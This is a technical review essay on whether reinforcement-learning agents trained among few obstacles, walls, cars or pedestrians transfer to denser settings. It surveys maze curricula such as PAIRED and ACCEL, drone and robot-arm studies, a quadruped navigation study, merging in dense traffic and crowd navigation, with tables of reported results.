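### An unequal comparison in the early work

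Differences in wall budgets also distorted the first evidence for PAIRED. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the original 2020 experiments gave PAIRED a budget of 50 blocks but domain randomisation only 25. PAIRED's advantage could therefore have come from the extra walls rather than its teacher. When both methods had 50 blocks, domain randomisation outperformed PAIRED.

With 25 blocks each, domain randomisation also beat PAIRED on average, at about 40 per cent against 20. PAIRED did better in Labyrinth and Maze2, but only by about 10 percentage points. A fair comparison between a curriculum and random training therefore requires the same range of densities for both.

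### When the teacher leaves the maze empty

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found another problem with PAIRED. Its teacher used fewer and fewer blocks as training progressed and often produced empty mazes. It could do this even with a fixed budget by placing blocks on top of each other. The agents learned little about navigation. In 12 test mazes, they succeeded in only 24 per cent of attempts when the teacher had a budget of 25 blocks during training, and 21 per cent when its budget varied between 0 and 60.

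The researchers attribute the drift to the teacher settling too early on a narrow set of designs. To prevent this, they gave the teacher an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping its choices varied. The teacher then built more complex mazes, and success rose to 45 per cent with the 25-block budget and 52 per cent with the wider range.

This result is less direct evidence against keeping mazes sparse than it appears, because the bonus made the mazes more varied as well as changing the number of walls. The two agents also received a similar bonus, which encouraged them to explore. An experiment on density alone would keep the bonus and limit the number of walls.

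PAIRED does not always drift this way either. In the 25-block runs by Jiang and colleagues, its mazes slowly became more complex. It did drift similarly in their car-racing experiment, where the teacher produced ever simpler tracks on which the second agent still beat the first. The first agent eventually could not drive even the game's original, easier tracks. Rewarding a teacher for the difference between two agents does not push it to make environments harder if an easy one keeps that difference large.

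### Growing mazes from empty rooms

ACCEL also begins with empty rooms, but its edits soon add many blocks. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, its training mazes ended up with considerably more blocks and longer solution routes than those of the other methods. The agent could reliably solve only mazes with few blocks and short routes after 5,000 updates, but by 20,000 it solved almost all the mazes the researchers sampled from its training history.

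To find out whether starting from empty mazes mattered, the researchers also started ACCEL from random mazes with 0 to 60 blocks. The table gives success rates in some of the 12 test mazes and the average over all 12.

| Test maze | Random | Robust PLR | ACCEL, random start | ACCEL, empty start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 45 | 55 | 97 | 86 |
| Maze | 43 | 54 | 52 | 72 |
| Maze2 | 49 | 74 | 93 | 100 |
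| SixteenRooms2 | 53 | 49 | 62 | 92 |
| PerfectMaze | 45 | 62 | 88 | 93 |
| Average of 12 | 62 | 71 | 88 | 90 |

The two versions of ACCEL scored almost the same, so starting sparse was not the main reason for its success in mazes. Editing mattered much more. In a shorter experiment of 10,000 updates, ACCEL with a random start averaged 79 per cent, but only 58 per cent when the researchers replaced the edited mazes with the same number of new random ones.

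The comparison with random training favors ACCEL. All methods had the same number of updates, but ACCEL used 369 million steps, more than twice as many as random training, because it had to try out each edited maze. With an equal number of steps, random training would have had over 40,000 updates. Random training achieved near-perfect results after 500 million steps with 50 blocks, which suggests that the extra updates would have closed some of the gap.

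ACCEL's lead also shrank in later tests. Mediratta and colleagues measured an average of 61 per cent over five runs and 75 per cent over ten, down from the original 90. They note that the original evaluation ran many episodes in parallel, which favoured short ones. If an evaluation stops after a set number of finished episodes, quick successes are more likely to count than failures, which last until the time limit. This probably inflated the other methods' scores in the table as well.

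Starting simple made a bigger difference for a simulated two-legged robot. ACCEL's average return was 203 when it started with easy terrain and 141 when it started with random terrain. The terrain settings included stump height and gap width, so this result concerns difficulty more than density. The researchers suggest that agents facing very hard terrain may learn only to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling, instead of learning to walk. Random mazes don't have this problem, because walls only block the agent's way and the goal is sometimes a few steps from the start, even in a dense maze.

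### Lava instead of walls

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring how density affects transfer. The agent crosses a 7 by 7 grid with up to 20 lava tiles, and touching one ends the episode without reward. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the number of tiles for random training. A uniform draw makes every number from 0 to 20 equally likely, while a binomial draw favors numbers near the average.

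| Training | No lava | 10 tiles | 20 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, binomial | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Random, uniform | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Robust PLR, uniform | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ACCEL, empty start | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Uniform random training did better at every test density, which supports covering the whole range. But each figure is the average of only five runs, and the runs varied a lot. Its standard error was 0.15 with 10 tiles and 0.12 with 20.

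ACCEL did best at every density, although it started with no lava. It soon trained on more lava than the other methods, so this result is only about a sparse start. The experiment didn't include a version of ACCEL with a random start, so we can't tell how much the empty start contributed.

### Much larger mazes

The ACCEL paper also reports tests in mazes of 51 by 51 squares, where an episode could last more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL solved the maze in 53 per cent of attempts and robust PLR in 25 per cent, while the other methods failed. At 101 by 101 squares, ACCEL solved 8 per cent when training had started from empty rooms and 7 per cent when it had started from random mazes. Robust PLR and random training each solved 4 per cent.

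These mazes test size more than density. With corridors one square wide, a maze with a single route between any two squares is about 43 per cent wall at 15 by 15 and 48 per cent at 51 by 51. The mazes are difficult because the agent has to explore for far longer than it ever did in training.

Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping their left hand on the wall until the exit appeared. This works in a maze of any size if all the walls are connected. Robust PLR agents trained with only 25 blocks learned a similar right-hand rule, so agents can learn to follow walls even in fairly sparse mazes. In an almost empty room, an agent can usually walk straight to the goal once it sees it, so it has little reason to learn wall-following. That may be why training in mazes with so few walls transferred badly.

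### Start sparse, stay sparse or cover the range?

For agents trained on random mazes, the results favour including dense mazes over using only sparse ones. At least in mazes, training doesn't have to start with sparse layouts, because ACCEL did equally well when it started with random ones.

It is still unclear whether it is better to train on the whole range of wall counts or only on dense mazes. The 50-block agents did very well without ever training on a distribution with a lower block budget. But their mazes varied widely in difficulty, since random placement can put the goal next to the agent or at the end of a long detour, so mazes with a fixed number of walls may already provide a mix of easy and hard problems. To compare the two approaches, researchers would need to train some agents with 0 to 60 blocks and others with exactly 50, for the same number of steps, and test them in the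 same way.

When an algorithm chooses the mazes, the block budget doesn't reliably indicate how dense they are. Mediratta and colleagues tested six versions of PAIRED with budgets of 25 blocks and 0 to 60 blocks, and three versions did better with each. Robust PLR averaged 64 per cent with 25 blocks, about the same as the 61 per cent they measured for ACCEL with the wider range. A PAIRED teacher with 60 blocks available can leave the maze almost empty, while PLR can select the hardest mazes possible with 25. To measure the effect of density under these methods, experimenters would have to count the walls in the mazes the agent trained on.

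## Does training among few obstacles prepare a robot for many?

Robots that trained in empty space do badly among obstacles, much like agents that trained in nearly empty mazes. Robots that trained among a moderate number of obstacles can handle several times as many, but their success depends heavily on how they learned to respond when something is in the way. For most of the robots described below, the first collision ends the run.

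### A drone from an empty arena

In *Air Learning*, Krishnan, Boroujerdian and colleagues (2019) trained simulated drones to fly to a target in an arena 50 metres square. One version of the arena had no obstacles and another had five to ten fixed ones. The hardest had five fixed obstacles and up to five that moved at 1 to 2.5 metres per second. The drones learned with DQN from a depth image, their velocity and the target's position. The table shows the percentage of successful flights on 100 random layouts of each arena.

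| Trained with | No obstacles | Fixed | Fixed and moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 91 | 53 | 32 |
| Fixed | – | 84 | – |
| Fixed and moving | 89 | 74 | 61 |

In each test environment, the drone that had trained there did best. The drone trained in the empty arena trailed it by 31 points among fixed obstacles and by 29 among moving ones. The gaps were much smaller when a drone moved from a harder environment to an easier one. The drone trained with moving obstacles trailed by only 2 points in the empty arena and 10 among fixed obstacles.

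The networks also differed, because Krishnan and colleagues searched for the best size separately in each arena. The network trained in the empty arena had five layers and the one trained with moving obstacles had seven, but the best one for fixed obstacles had only four, so depth probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The researchers chose each network by its score in its own arena, which inflates the matched results a little, though hardly by 30 points.

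The drone trained in the empty arena used its camera. Without the depth image, its success there fell from 91 to 7 per cent, presumably because it needed the image to avoid the outer walls. But flying around an obstacle and back on course is a different skill from turning away from a wall at the edge. The drone lost 38 percentage points with ten obstacles in the arena, which is still very sparse at 0.004 obstacles per square metre.

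A drone trained at several obstacle densities can still fail at a higher one. *Time-optimal Flight in Cluttered Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a policy trained in 100 environments of varying density. It never crashed in tests with obstacles 3 to 5 metres apart or more, but it crashed in a third of flights when they were 1 to 3 metres apart, denser than anything in training. No drone in that study trained at the closest spacing, so we can't tell how many of the crashes were avoidable. Training among fixed obstacles can carry over to moving ones. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained this way succeeded in 64 per cent of simulated trials with dense moving obstacles.

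### Why simple scenes teach a straight line

Ichter, Harrison and Pavone (2017), in *Learning Sampling Distributions for Robot Motion Planning*, used a neural network to guide a motion planner. The planner scatters points over the space, links neighbouring points where the way between them is free, and searches the links for a good route. They trained the network on successful plans so that it would put more of the points where good routes tend to run. Because the network had worked solutions for dense scenes as well as sparse ones, it never had to find a route by trial and error, and rare reward could not hold back its training in dense scenes.

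In an extended version of the study, the researchers trained separate networks on mazes of low, medium and high complexity. The simplest mazes had two walls of up to two steps each, and the most complex had six walls of up to four steps. They then tested each network on new mazes of all three kinds. Among the trained networks, the worst result came from training on low complexity and testing on high. Training at the test complexity was always best or nearly best, although every trained network did better than scattering the points evenly.

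With few obstacles, the best route runs almost straight to the goal. The network could therefore do well in training by putting points in the middle of the space, with velocities towards the goal, and making little use of the obstacle map. The transformer that learned a sum instead of a product took a similar shortcut.

Once exploration was no longer a problem, training in dense scenes prepared this planner for dense scenes better than training in sparse ones did. This suggests that when sparse training does work better on a robot, easier exploration may be the reason, though the parity results show that it need not be the only one.

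### Larger obstacles and more cautious arms

Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, varied the size of a single obstacle rather than the number of obstacles. They used PPO to train a simulated robot arm to touch a small target without hitting itself or a sphere placed at random nearby. Each agent trained with one sphere size. The table shows the agents' results in tests with a sphere of 10 cm radius, as percentages of attempts. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other three from 100%.

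| Radius in training | Reached target | Hit sphere | Hit itself | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sphere | 75.8 | 21.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 cm | 84.4 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 cm | 84.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 10 cm | 82.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| 20 cm | 81.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| 30 cm | 80.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 11.7 |

Weihing and Eivazi conclude that training with larger obstacles transfers better to smaller ones than the reverse. The table supports this for collisions with the sphere, which fall steadily as the training sphere grows, but the share of attempts that reach the target falls too. Agents trained with small spheres hit the test sphere more often than the agent trained at the test size, but they also reached the target slightly more often (84.4% against 82.6%). The difference in reaching the target is within the variation between the five training runs, while the difference in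 collisions is well outside it.

The last column helps explain this, as agents trained with larger spheres were more likely to run out of time without touching anything, which looks like excessive caution. Because the size never changed during training, an agent could learn one safe distance and keep to it. That distance would be too short for larger spheres and longer than necessary for smaller ones. Varying the size during training might fix both problems, but the experiment didn't include an agent trained this way.

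The success rate of the agent trained without a sphere fell from 84.4 per cent with a 2.5 cm sphere to 60.3 per cent with a 30 cm one. This drop is limited evidence about transfer, because the agent's inputs didn't include the sphere's position. The agent had no way to avoid the sphere, so its success rate only reflects how often the sphere was out of the way.

A robot can also master a simpler setting easily and still be almost unprepared for a harder one. In the same study, an arm that practised reaching within a 30 cm cube succeeded every time after 1.5 million steps, but reached only 4 per cent of targets spread over its full range. An arm trained over the full range reached 98.9 per cent of targets there and 100 per cent in the cube. This comparison varied the size of the workspace and included no obstacles. As in the laser experiment, training directly in the harder setting already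 worked.

### A four-legged robot at four times its training density

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of higher densities. Language-model agents designed and ran most of its experiments under rules set by the researchers. The robot is a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1 with a ready-made walking controller. The policy being trained takes as input 64 laser distance measurements, the direction and distance of the goal, and its own recent commands. In most versions, it outputs forward, sideways and turning speeds.

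All the policies trained in a 30-by-30-metre room with 0.04 pillars per square metre (about 36 pillars). The tests used densities from 0.01 to 0.16 pillars per square metre (about 9 to 144 pillars), with 100 episodes at each density. The researchers focused on density because changing the shape or size of the obstacles had lowered the success rate by less than 10 percentage points, while the highest density lowered it by tens of points.

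They combined the six success rates into one score:

S = (S<sub>0.01</sub> + S<sub>0.02</sub> + S<sub>0.04</sub> + 1.5 · S<sub>0.08</sub> + 2 · S<sub>0.12</sub> + 2.5 · S<sub>0.16</sub>) / 9

Densities above the training density carry two-thirds of the weight in the score. A policy that succeeds in 95 per cent of episodes at the three lowest densities and in 80, 60 and 40 per cent at the other three has an unweighted average of 77.5 but a score of 69.4.

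The starting policies scored very differently even though they had all trained at the same density:

| Starting policy | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO, with a planned route as extra information in training | 85.83 |
| PPO | 83.00 |
| Imitation of a demonstrator, with velocities as output | 78.72 |
| Imitation of a demonstrator, with waypoints as output | 63.39 |
| Offline reinforcement learning from the same demonstrations | 62.98 |

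The gap between the best and the worst is almost 23 points. Every score except the last comes from a single training run, and the methods differ in how much data they use and where it comes from, so the exact ranking isn't reliable. Still, the two PPO policies, which learned by trying actions themselves, lost the least as density rose. The other three relied on recordings of a demonstrator.

### The demonstrator that never sidestepped

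The demonstrator was a large part of the problem. It was a program that had the position of every pillar, planned a route around them and followed it by turning and driving forward. It never sidestepped in any of the 8.65 million recorded frames, although the robot can move sideways at up to 0.6 metres per second.

Two failed experiments led to this discovery. In the first, the agents altered the policy's observations to imitate other obstacle densities and trained it to respond consistently across them. It became consistent largely by reacting less to its laser readings, which then affected its turning half as much as before, and its score fell to 73.96. In the second, the agents gave the policy more capacity and a stronger incentive to avoid obstacles, but it was still learning from a teacher that hardly ever demonstrated the evasive movements it needed.

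The agents then changed the demonstrator so that it braked and sidestepped near obstacles, recorded new demonstrations and trained the same kind of policy on them. The score rose from 78.72 to 90.96, averaged over three runs, the best result of any trained policy in the study. To reach this score, the policy must have succeeded in at least 67 per cent of episodes at 0.16 pillars per square metre, four times the density it trained at, even if it never failed at the other five densities.

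Similar demonstrations did not help a policy that outputs waypoints; it scored 8.06 in a single run. The separate controller that steers the robot towards those waypoints can only turn and drive forward, so a demonstration of braking and stepping aside became an instruction to stop. When the agents adjusted the controller's lookahead distance and added a small sideways correction, the waypoint policy trained on the old demonstrations improved from 63.39 to 78.48.

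Other changes also affected performance. Doubling the reward for progress towards the goal raised the better PPO policy from 85.83 to 88.80. Making future rewards count for less lowered its average to 65.48, with large differences between runs. A filter that slows the robot when it is heading for an obstacle raised another policy from 87.54 to 92.43 without any training, though the experimenters chose the filter's setting using the same densities they tested on.

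These experiments don't show which training density is best, because Zhang and colleagues never varied it. A policy trained at 0.16 might have beaten all the others in dense rooms, or it might have failed to learn. The results do show that comparing densities could easily give the wrong answer if the robot can't sidestep or never sees it done. For example, training among more pillars wouldn't have helped the waypoint controller move sideways.

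### Burning tiles and missing steps

Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, did vary the obstacles during training. Their agent crosses an 8 by 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 10 points at the goal, and stepping on a burning tile costs 1 point and ends the episode. Starting from a very difficult map, a search algorithm generated five easier ones. It measured complexity as

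c = 1 − (open shortest routes) / (all shortest routes)

An 8 by 8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners. The third map, with a complexity of 0.48, had only three burning tiles, but they blocked almost half of those routes.

The agent used Q-learning. Agents that trained on just one of the six maps for 300,000 steps all scored 0 per cent on the hardest map, including the agent that had trained on it. The others trained on a sequence of maps, with 50,000 steps on each:

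| Training sequence | Total steps | Success on map 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Maps 1 to 6 | 300,000 | 100% |
| Maps 2 to 6 | 250,000 | 100% |
| Maps 3 to 6 | 200,000 | 100% |
| Maps 4 to 6 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Maps 5 and 6 | 100,000 | 0% |

The sequence from map 4 succeeded with half the steps of direct training, so extra practice can't explain the difference. The agent that trained only on map 6 had an average return of exactly 0 in the test. It apparently learned to stay off the burning tiles without ever reaching the goal, much as the two-legged robots may have learned only to avoid falling. The agents trained on a single easier map averaged −1, the return for walking into a fire.

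Every training sequence ended on the hardest map, so this is evidence for an explicit curriculum, not for zero-shot transfer. Training only on sparse maps failed, as did training only on the dense map. Unlike the agents trained on a single map, the curriculum agents also returned to fully random exploration at the start of each map. These restarts can't fully explain the curriculum agents' success, because the agent trained on maps 5 and 6 also restarted its exploration once and still failed.

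The order of the maps may matter less than which maps are in the sequence. Liu and David also trained agents on 30 random sequences of six maps, and between 10 and 63 per cent of these succeeded, depending on the number of steps. Sorting the same sequences from easy to hard made almost no difference. The generated curriculum succeeded at every step budget, perhaps because its maps were more similar to the hardest one. If the random sequences didn't end on that map, that could also explain part of the gap.

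The number of burning tiles was a poor guide to a map's difficulty. An agent trained only on the third map, which had three fires, never accumulated a positive reward during training, although agents did on the fourth and fifth maps. The task also required narrower skills than a real robot needs. The start and goal never moved, so the agent could reuse much of a memorised route from one map to the next without learning to recognise a fire and go around it.

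### What a sparse scene calls for

Designers of training environments sometimes assign a separate skill to each density. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) trains warehouse robots in layouts with different numbers of objects. Layouts with 2 to 5 objects are meant to teach the robot to drive long distances and follow a route. Those with 9 to 12 are meant to teach it to notice one obstacle at a time, steer around it and return to its path. Those with 30 to 38 leave only about half the floor free and are meant to teach it to squeeze through gaps and react to objects that appear late from behind others. This division is design reasoning rather than a measured result, though it fits the case of the drone that could fly to a target but not around an obstacle.

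We can estimate how often each skill is needed in the four-legged robot's room. The robot and the pillars each have a radius of 0.3 metres, so a straight walk is clear only if no pillar's centre lies within 0.6 metres of the line. Two pillars block the gap between them if their centres are less than 1.2 metres apart. For randomly placed pillars, ignoring the edges of the room, this gives:

| Pillars per square metre | Pillars in the room | Straight 15-metre walks that are clear | Pillars with a neighbour too close to pass between |
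|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 84% | 4% |
| 0.04 | 36 | 49% | 17% |
| 0.16 | 144 | 6% | 52% |

At a density of 0.01, the robot can usually walk straight to its goal, and most rooms contain no blocked gap. It can learn there to head for the goal and pass a lone pillar, but it would get very little practice at going around a cluster or choosing between gaps. At 0.04, about half of the straight routes to the goal need a detour, and a typical room has around six pillars that form a blocked gap with a neighbour. The robot therefore meets small versions of the dense problem during training, which may be why some policies did so well at four times that density.

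Some situations will still be missing or very rare at 0.04, such as a long row of blocked gaps that forces the robot to turn back. A designer could add a few such rows to an otherwise sparse room, so the robot practises the detour without having to cross a crowded room to reach its goal.

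## Does training in light traffic or thin crowds transfer to dense ones?

Training in light traffic or thin crowds usually transfers less well than training in dense ones, provided the dense training works. In the clearest comparison, a simulated robot that trained in a dense crowd did better in both dense and thin crowds than one that trained in a thin crowd. But an agent that trains directly in dense traffic can learn to stand still, and starting in lighter traffic can prevent this.

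### How traffic differs from pillars

Unlike fixed obstacles such as pillars, cars and pedestrians respond to each other, so adding more of them changes how they all behave. Drivers on a busy road slow down and leave smaller gaps. A car merging from a side lane can wait for a gap in light traffic, but in dense traffic it may have to get another driver to make one.

Density also changes what the agent gains by waiting. A waiting car will eventually get a gap in light traffic, but in dense traffic it may wait forever. It still won't crash while it waits, so waiting can look like the best choice to an agent that isn't yet good at merging. In some tasks, having fewer other agents also means less reward, but on roads and in crowds the other agents are mostly obstacles.

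### The car that never merged

In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car to merge onto a main road from a side lane. The main road was 150 metres long, and dense traffic meant 10 to 14 cars moving at about 5 metres per second, sometimes less than 2 metres apart. The agent learned with DQN. It gained 1 point for reaching a goal 50 metres beyond the merge point and lost 1 point for a collision.

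When trained directly in dense traffic, the agent learned to stay still in the merge lane. The researchers therefore trained it with 5 to 12 cars before raising the density. The resulting agent collided in 2 per cent of 1,000 dense test scenarios. The rate was about 0.6 per cent for two versions that had information about how cooperative each driver was. All three ran out of time much less often than planners that searched ahead at every step.

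The reward helps explain why the agent preferred to wait. Driving from the merge point to the goal takes about 10 seconds, or 20 decisions, and each decision multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.95. At the merge point, the goal is therefore worth only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 points, while an immediate crash costs a full point. Standing still is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of merging safely, trying is better than waiting only if

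0.36 · p − (1 − p) > 0

which requires *p* to be above about 74 per cent. If cars are spread at random along the road, a 4-metre car that enters without looking fits into a gap about 74 per cent of the time with 5 cars, but only 34 per cent with 14. This is a rough calculation that ignores braking. It suggests that a beginner needs very little skill to profit from trying in the lightest traffic and a good deal in the densest.

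An agent that waits also never finds out that drivers can be helpful. Each simulated driver has a cooperation level *c* between 0 and 1, and gives way if

(merging car's time to the merge point) < c · (driver's own time to the merge point)

The drivers predict these times by assuming that every car keeps its current speed. A stationary car would never arrive, so no driver gives way to it.

This is strong evidence that direct dense training can fail, but weaker evidence about how much a sparse start helps. Bouton and colleagues give no scores for the directly trained agent, and they don't say whether it had as many training steps. The first stage wasn't purely sparse either, since 10 to 12 cars also count as dense traffic. The curriculum ended in dense traffic, so this wasn't zero-shot transfer. The researchers say a reward for moving forward at each step might also help, but they found the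 curriculum more practical because complex rewards need a lot of tuning.

### Training in both thin and dense crowds

Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, trained a simulated robot with PPO in either a thin or a dense crowd and tested it in both, a comparison the merging study lacks. The thin crowd had 5 pedestrians on a circle of 4-metre radius, and the dense one had 20 on a circle of 6-metre radius. Each training run lasted 20 million steps.

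The researchers used two rewards, a standard one and one that also penalised sudden changes in how sharply the robot turned. For comparison, they tested two rule-based methods that need no training. ORCA rules out velocities that would lead to a collision, and the Social Force Model treats people as if they pushed each other away. The table shows percentages of 5,000 test episodes.

| Method | Trained in | Success, thin | Success, dense | Collisions, thin | Collisions, dense |
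|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | thin crowd | 92.9 | 68.0 | 6.6 | 31.2 |
| Standard reward | dense crowd | 96.3 | 87.0 | 3.7 | 12.9 |
| Smoothness reward | thin crowd | 97.0 | 70.5 | 3.0 | 24.7 |
| Smoothness reward | dense crowd | 97.6 | 90.2 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| ORCA | – | 95.7 | 74.4 | 4.3 | 21.8 |
| Social Force | – | 59.8 | 14.4 | 1.4 | 16.5 |

The transfer claim fails for this robot. In the dense tests, dense training beat thin training by 19 percentage points with the standard reward and by almost 20 with the smoothness reward. The robots trained in the thin crowd did worse there than ORCA, which uses no learning. Dense training also did better in the thin tests, but only by 3.4 and 0.6 points, respectively.

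The reward may partly explain why dense training worked here but not in the merging study. This robot gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses only 0.25 for a collision. Ignoring delays and the small penalties for passing too close, trying earns more on average than doing nothing if the robot succeeds in more than 20 per cent of its attempts, compared with 74 per cent for the merging car. Standing still also risked a collision, because the pedestrians couldn't see the robot and could walk into it.

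That invisibility makes the experiment a poor guide to traffic in which others give way. The number of pedestrians also quadrupled, while density rose only from about 0.10 to 0.18 per square metre because the circle was larger, so the results don't separate the effect of number from that of density. A robot training in a crowd of 20 probably also has more close encounters in the same number of steps, which gives it more practice at the difficult part of the task. The researchers varied the test scenarios across ten random seeds but report no repeated training runs. Training in the thin crowd with the standard reward was unstable, so a second run might have scored differently. Variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the gap of almost 20 points with the smoothness reward, because that training was more stable.

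### A range of traffic densities

A designer who expects dense traffic can train an agent on a range of densities instead of a single one. Li, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, compared the two approaches in PGDrive, a simulator that assembles random road networks. One agent trained at a density of 0.1 vehicles per 10 metres of lane, or one vehicle every 100 metres, and another at densities drawn at random between 0 and 0.4.

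The agent trained on the range did better than the one trained at a fixed density at every test density, including 0.5 and 0.6, which neither had trained on. This resembles the lava experiment, where covering the whole range of tile counts also worked best. But the range was both more varied and, on average, twice as dense as the fixed setting, and the researchers didn't train an agent at 0.4 alone, which might have worked just as well.

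The simulator's reward also discouraged standing still, because the car earned points for every metre it advanced. This is much like the alternative that Bouton and colleagues considered. An experiment with this reward can't show whether light traffic is needed to get an agent moving.

Many driving studies test at higher densities without training an agent there. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a driving agent trained with 20 other vehicles reached its destination in 57 per cent of tests with 20 vehicles and 33 per cent with 40. The other methods had success rates of 20 to 27 per cent with 40. Such drops may partly reflect a harder test, as with the drone's crashes at the closest spacing. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025), higher density increased travel times but did not affect success.

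### Unfamiliar drivers

Agents can also become better prepared for dense traffic without ever training in it. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, kept the training density fixed and varied the other drivers. In one version, all drivers had the simulator's default settings. In the other, each had its own top speed, braking strength, following distance and eagerness to change lanes. The researchers then tested both agents in a more realistic simulator. These are the percentages of freeway episodes without a collision:

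| Drivers in training | 0.14 vehicles per second (as in training) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 98.9 | 93.9 | 66.5 |
| Varied settings | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The first agent failed in a third of episodes when traffic increased by 43 per cent, and varied drivers removed the problem. In a similar merging task, the first agent's success rate fell from 95.9 to 91.9 per cent as traffic rose by 59 per cent, while the second agent's stayed at about 98 per cent.

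Light traffic can therefore prepare an agent well for somewhat denser traffic if the drivers in it are varied enough. Perhaps the denser traffic produced behaviour that the default drivers rarely showed in training, such as harder braking or tighter gaps. But Lin and colleagues counted any episode without a collision as a success, which favours cautious driving. The agent trained with varied drivers earned a slightly lower average reward in the merging tests at all three densities, despite its higher success rate. Again, no agent trained in the heavier traffic.

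### A curriculum that kept density constant

Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, combined variety with a schedule. They compared four ways to train a robot to cross a crowd, each lasting 10,000 episodes:

- *Baseline* training used 5 pedestrians crossing a circle, all controlled by ORCA. This was much the same as the thin crowd in the study by Zhou and colleagues.
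- *Curriculum* training used the circle for the first half and then a square with 10 pedestrians, some of whom stopped and became fixed obstacles.
- *Diverse* training stayed in the circle but controlled some pedestrians with ORCA and others with the Social Force Model.
- *Combined* training followed the curriculum and added the diverse pedestrians in its second half.

They trained three kinds of policy in each way. CADRL processes each pedestrian separately, LSTM-RL processes them in order of distance, and SARL learns how much attention to give each one. They then tested the policies in four new settings, two larger than in training and two with twice the density. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes across all four.

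| Training | CADRL | LSTM-RL | SARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73 | 56 | 83 |
| Curriculum | 77 | 25 | 80 |
| Diverse | 73 | 61 | 84 |
| Combined | 74 | 49 | 95 |

Combined training was clearly best for SARL, cutting its collisions from 17 to 4 per cent. The curriculum alone reduced them to 7 per cent, but the robot ran out of time in 13 per cent of episodes. The same curriculum harmed LSTM-RL. Each figure comes from 200 test episodes, so differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance.

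These results are often relevant to crowded tests but are weak evidence about the effect of training density, because density never changed during training. The square had twice as many pedestrians as the circle and about twice the area, so both had 0.1 pedestrians per square metre. The averages also combine larger tests with denser ones, so SARL's gain could have come mainly from either.

Sigal and colleagues made one comparison between a schedule and a fixed mixture. They report that choosing the circle or the square at random in every episode generally led to worse performance than the two-stage curriculum, but they give no figures.

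### When the inputs fail before the skill does

A policy can also fail at higher densities because of how it receives information. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained robots with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3 by 3 metre arena and tested them with up to 21. This is extremely crowded, at 1.2 to 1.8 pedestrians per square metre in training and 2.3 in the densest test. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without colliding.

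| Method | 11 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| Without the limit on neighbours | 96.2 | 94.8 | 25.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Without the extra reward | 95.8 | 95.6 | 92.6 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 |
| SARL | 47.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 16.6 | 9.8 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |

The second row is the most informative. The policy's input has a fixed number of slots, each describing one pedestrian, sorted by distance. Unused slots hold a constant value. The full method fills only a limited number of slots with the nearest pedestrians, even when more are present. Without that limit, the 17th slot stays empty throughout training and is first filled when a 17th pedestrian appears in a test.

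This is disastrous because the training software rescales every input:

rescaled input = (input − average in training) / (spread in training)

If an input slot has always held the same value, its spread is close to zero, so an ordinary reading becomes extreme. The two versions scored the same with 15 pedestrians, but with 17 the version without the limit fell to 25 per cent. It had presumably learned to avoid people as well as the other version had, but its inputs no longer made sense. Researchers comparing training densities with this design could easily mistake a formatting problem for a failure of transfer.

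The extra reward, a penalty for coming too close to people, had a smaller effect. The total penalty grows with the number of people nearby, so in a dense crowd it could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal and again encourage the robot to freeze. The researchers therefore reduced the penalty per person as the crowd around the robot grew. With 21 pedestrians, the full method scored 86.4 per cent, compared with 80.4 with an unadjusted penalty and 79.6 with no penalty.

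All the learned policies trained for 12 million steps, so the comparisons between designs are fairly well controlled. But the densest test had 21 pedestrians, only 31 per cent more than the densest training setting, and there was no robot trained with 21 to compare against.

### From 140 agents to 20,000

The number of agents can grow much more when their density does not increase. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, Choe (2026) trained a single policy to steer many agents around a grid. Each agent gets a new goal when it reaches its old one, and the reward is the total number of goals the agents reach in a step. Choe trained the policy on small maps with at most 140 agents, then ran it on much larger maps with up to 20,000.

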